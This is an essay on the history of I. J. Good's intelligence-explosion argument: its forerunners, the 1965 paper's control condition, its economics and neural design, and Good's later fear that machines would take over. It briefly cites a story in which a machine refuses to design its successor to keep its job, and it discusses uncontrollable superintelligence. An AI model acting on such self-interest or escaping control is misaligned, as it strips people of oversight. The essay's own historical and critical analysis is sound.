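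Good had been writing about computers for some time before he went to IBM. In January 1958 he gave a lecture in Britain called "Can a Machine Make Probability Judgments?" His 1965 paper also cites his 1951 review of a book by Hartree, so the IBM lecture may not have been his first statement of the explosion idea.

The other name that often comes up is John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to establish the design of the modern computer. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Mathematicians use the term for a point near which a function behaves wildly. Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of them had chosen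 the term. He described a sudden break in history, as Good later did, but did not mention intelligent machines, which were Good's reason for expecting one.

Von Neumann came much closer in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He asked how complicated an automaton must be to build others as complicated as itself. Below a "critical size", he said, each automaton can produce only simpler ones. Above it, the process can become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". lukeprog considers this very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

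Of these forerunners, only von Neumann's lectures describe a machine that makes a better machine. But von Neumann was concerned with construction and complexity, and his automata did not have to be intelligent. In Good's argument, the first machine can make a better one because it is skilled at the intellectual work of design. Von Neumann also used "critical size" for the point at which machines could build more complex ones, while Good used it for the point at which a mechanical brain became useful.

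Good's lecture provides no evidence that he had heard of von Neumann's Illinois lectures, although they share some vocabulary. The only work by von Neumann among Good's references is a contribution to the book *Automata Studies*, which he cited on how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. The list contains nothing by Turing, and Good gave no source for the explosion. "Critical size" and "explosion" were familiar from nuclear physics, so the two mathematicians could easily have chosen them independently.

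Good returned to the subject in 1962 with an essay called "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence". The title names the question he had left to the last few sentences at IBM, and lukeprog lists the essay with the 1965 paper among the later works on the explosion idea. Good published it in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited, with the biologist John Maynard Smith in charge of the biology. The essay could have reached many more people than an IBM research report, because commercial publishers brought the book out in Britain and the United States. French and German translations followed, as did a paperback in 1965.

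## The 1965 paper and how its argument has fared

Good gave the explosion argument its best-known form in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", published in the series *Advances in Computers* in 1965. He based it on talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The title page lists him at Oxford, but he thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* lists him there as a consultant to the Communications Research Division, which worked for the NSA. He was employed by codebreakers while writing about intelligent machines, as he had been in 1958.

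### The argument and its condition

The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined such a machine as one that is far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

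Later writers often drop the condition, as the film-maker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, an institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, ends its quotation just before the condition. Yet the promise depends on that condition, and Good did not explain how to meet it. People who cannot control the machine would have to rely on its advice about controlling it, so it would need to be cooperative already, and they would need some way to recognise bad advice. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and objected that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

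Good considered a machine with interests of its own. He cited a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Good also replied to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

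The paper gives no calculation for this guess, but Good had sketched some reasoning in his 1962 essay on the social implications of AI, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* Good wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but going from there to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage to the cost. In 1965 he wrote that most of the struggle would be to match an ape.

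Newton's brain did not take much more to grow than anyone else's, but an engineer could not learn from this what to change in a machine. A machine that merely equalled Newton would also not meet Good's definition, so doubling the budget would have to produce one far better than Newton at physics and far better than anyone at everything else.

### What a machine is worth

To decide how much to spend, Good borrowed an estimate by the economist C. F. Carter that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good turned this into a unit. An ultraintelligent machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, so he thought a megakeynes, or a million times Keynes's value, might not be extravagant. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes, or £100 million, to build it. The prize is a billion times the stake, so the gamble breaks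 even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success. (The online transcription of the paper has lost a superscript and gives Good's own figure as "108".)

This calculation counts success as a benefit, although Good had just written that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain. The human race might become redundant. Suppose that a successful machine has a probability q of being worth a megakeynes, and otherwise does a megakeynes of harm. The break-even chance of success becomes

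1/(2q − 1) in a billion.

If q is 0.6, the required chance of success is five in a billion, which is still tiny. If q is 0.5, no chance of success, however high, justifies the money. Below 0.5, the project gets worse as success becomes more likely. The case for building the machine depends much more on its docility than on the odds of making it work.

Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a man at $10 each would cost about $100 billion. A millikeynes (£100 million) was then worth only about $280 million, so the design had to be economical, and most of the paper is about how to achieve this.

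### A brain made of overlapping circuits

Good expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once. He expected computers to be far faster than neurons, but the cortex has billions of neurons, each with thousands of connections. He acknowledged that reliable components might make so much parallelism unnecessary.

Good suggested giving the artificial neurons tiny radio transmitters and receivers to avoid wiring everything together. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and reinforcement would sharpen the tuning. A person would teach the machine by reward and punishment, much like a child, and artificial limbs and senses would help. An ordinary computer would do the more formal operations, as he had proposed in 1958.

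The machine would need to handle ordinary language, but Good did not think its builders had to solve the problem of meaning first, because with the right parameters the network could learn meanings from experience. This was close to what happened. Today's language models are large networks that learn to use words without anyone programming in their meanings, though they learn mostly by predicting text, with reinforcement added later.

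Good proposed subassembly theory to explain how such a network might think. In Hebb's theory, the assembly of neurons that stands for a concept is active for about half a second. Good added smaller, more tightly connected groups within each assembly. These subassemblies stay active after the assembly has broken up, typically for about ten seconds. They help determine which assembly becomes active next, and two concepts are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies.

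Good illustrated this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of π. If each digit has one assembly, the assembly for 6 cannot trigger the next digit on its own, because different digits follow 6 in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch they have memorised, the last six always determine the next. For example, the run 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 is followed by 5. Each digit leaves behind subassemblies that die away at different rates, so the ones still active record which digits came recently and in what order. Together they can activate the assembly for 5.

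The theory had to explain why activity does not spread through the whole cortex. Good proposed a central control that inhibits the inactive parts more strongly as total activity rises. He also suggested that connections strengthen or weaken in small random steps, so they would not all end up at full strength. He had no experiments of his own to test these ideas, and admitted that a proper quantitative theory would be difficult.

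### The statistics inside the machine

Much of the paper is recognisably the work of a statistician. Good treated remembering as a search for the most probable item given a set of clues, and one of the main difficulties was estimating the probabilities of events that had never occurred. He found this unsurprising, since people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances.

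A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, far too many to learn by counting how often each pair occurs. The Good–Turing formula can estimate how much probability to leave for all the unseen pairs together, but not which of them are more likely. Good turned to meaning to distinguish them. Someone who has never seen "ferry" and "fare" together can still see that they are associated, because "bus" and "fare" are. He proposed grouping words into overlapping "clumps" according to the other words they occur with. An ordinary computer might take too long to find the clumps, but a neural network could search in parallel. He wondered whether the brain does some of this work during sleep.

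He also used weight of evidence, the measure behind Turing's decibans, to represent the meaning of a statement. Let A be a possible next thought, and let H stand for the listener's recent thoughts and frame of mind. The meaning of a statement S is then the set of values, for every A and H, of

log [P(A | H, told S) / P(A | H, told not-S)].

Suppose a listener next thinks of an umbrella 20% of the time after hearing that it is raining, and 2% of the time after hearing that it is not. The ratio is 10, so the thought of an umbrella provides 10 decibans of evidence that the listener heard that it is raining.

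Good considered comparing S with no statement, but rejected this as a measure of meaning. A listener who already knew about the rain would hardly react to the statement, yet its meaning should not depend much on whether the listener already believes it. He called the formula a first approximation and did not suggest that anyone could calculate the full set of values.

### Does the explosion follow?

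The design might work without causing an explosion. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine is better than people at designing machines, so that part of the argument holds. But the definition assumes the hardest step, from a machine of roughly human ability to one that far surpasses everyone. Good supports that step only with his guess about doubling the cost.

The other weak point, carried over from the 1958 lecture, is that the improvements may shrink from one machine to the next. If each machine were 10% better than the last, the fiftieth successor would be 117 times as good as the first machine. But if the gains were 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines would never get more than about 21% better than the first. Even with steady gains of 10%, progress would be slow if each new design took twice as long as the one before.

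The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument to make these assumptions explicit. He starts with human-level AI and supposes that people extend the method that produced it to create AI more intelligent than any human. That AI is better than people at designing AI, so it produces a still better system, and repeating the step eventually leads to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The original method must therefore be extendible, and exactly copying a human brain might not be. Each gain in intelligence must also bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers added that disasters, or a decision not to proceed, could interrupt the process.

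Good replied to the worry about diminishing returns that small differences in ability among people seem to make large differences in what they design. Turing produced the idea of the computer, and an average person produces nothing comparable. This is some evidence that greater ability leads to better designs, but it does not show that this continues once the easier discoveries have been made. He has a better answer to the objection that intelligence must have a limit, which is that nobody has given a good reason to think the limit is close to the human level.

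In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a mind improves by using its gains to improve itself. He argued that human evolution counts against sharply diminishing returns, because brains grew several times larger over a few million years with no sign that further increases had stopped being worthwhile. But AI designers may need a new scientific discovery for each improvement, which natural selection did not need. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the question was open.

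A shortage of computing power could also slow the process, since even an excellent designer has to test ideas and wait for new hardware. Good's 1962 essay suggests a partial reply, because he wanted the machine to design a successor that was "far more economical" as well as larger. Such a successor might get more out of existing hardware, though finding those economies could itself take many experiments.

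### The forecasts, and a late change of mind

Good concluded in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. No such machine arrived. The forecast committed him to little more than even odds, but his more specific dates also failed. Muehlhauser found that in 1962 Good had guessed the machine would arrive in 1978 and cost between $50 million and $5 billion, and that by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) gives the later date as 1993 and reports that he based it roughly on when fast enough hardware would become cheap enough.

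Others shared Good's optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% within 50. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky show in the 1980s how neural networks can generate themselves. According to the IEEE Computer Society, Good later wished that Clarke had said the 1990s.

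Good also became less hopeful about the machine. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), the paper that led Randell to Colossus, he emphasised the machine's dangers as well as its promise and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In 1998, when he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award, he submitted a biographical note in the third person. It quoted the 1965 paper's opening sentence about survival and added that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

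Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony. After Good's death, his former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave a copy to Barrat, who published the passage. Barrat is unreliable on Bletchley, where he puts Good in "Hut 18", but here he was quoting a document. He calls the passage a U-turn, which is too strong, because Good expressed only a suspicion and had mentioned the possible extermination of the human race in his IBM lecture 40 years earlier. Virginia Tech reissued the opening of Good's paper in 2005 with "survival" unchanged, but a reprint is weak evidence of what he then believed.

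### When machines do only part of the work

Good imagined people building the first ultraintelligent machine and then leaving it to design later machines. By late 2026 machines were doing part of that design work without meeting his definition of ultraintelligence. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work people still have to do.

A modest speed-up at first would not rule out an explosion later. If machines do a fraction f of research work instantly and people take as long as before over the rest, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast when machines do half the work, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes when people have almost nothing left to do, which is fairly close to the threshold Good had in mind. But by the same arithmetic, if waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of the time and machines cannot shorten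 it, research can never go more than 10 times as fast, however clever the machines become.
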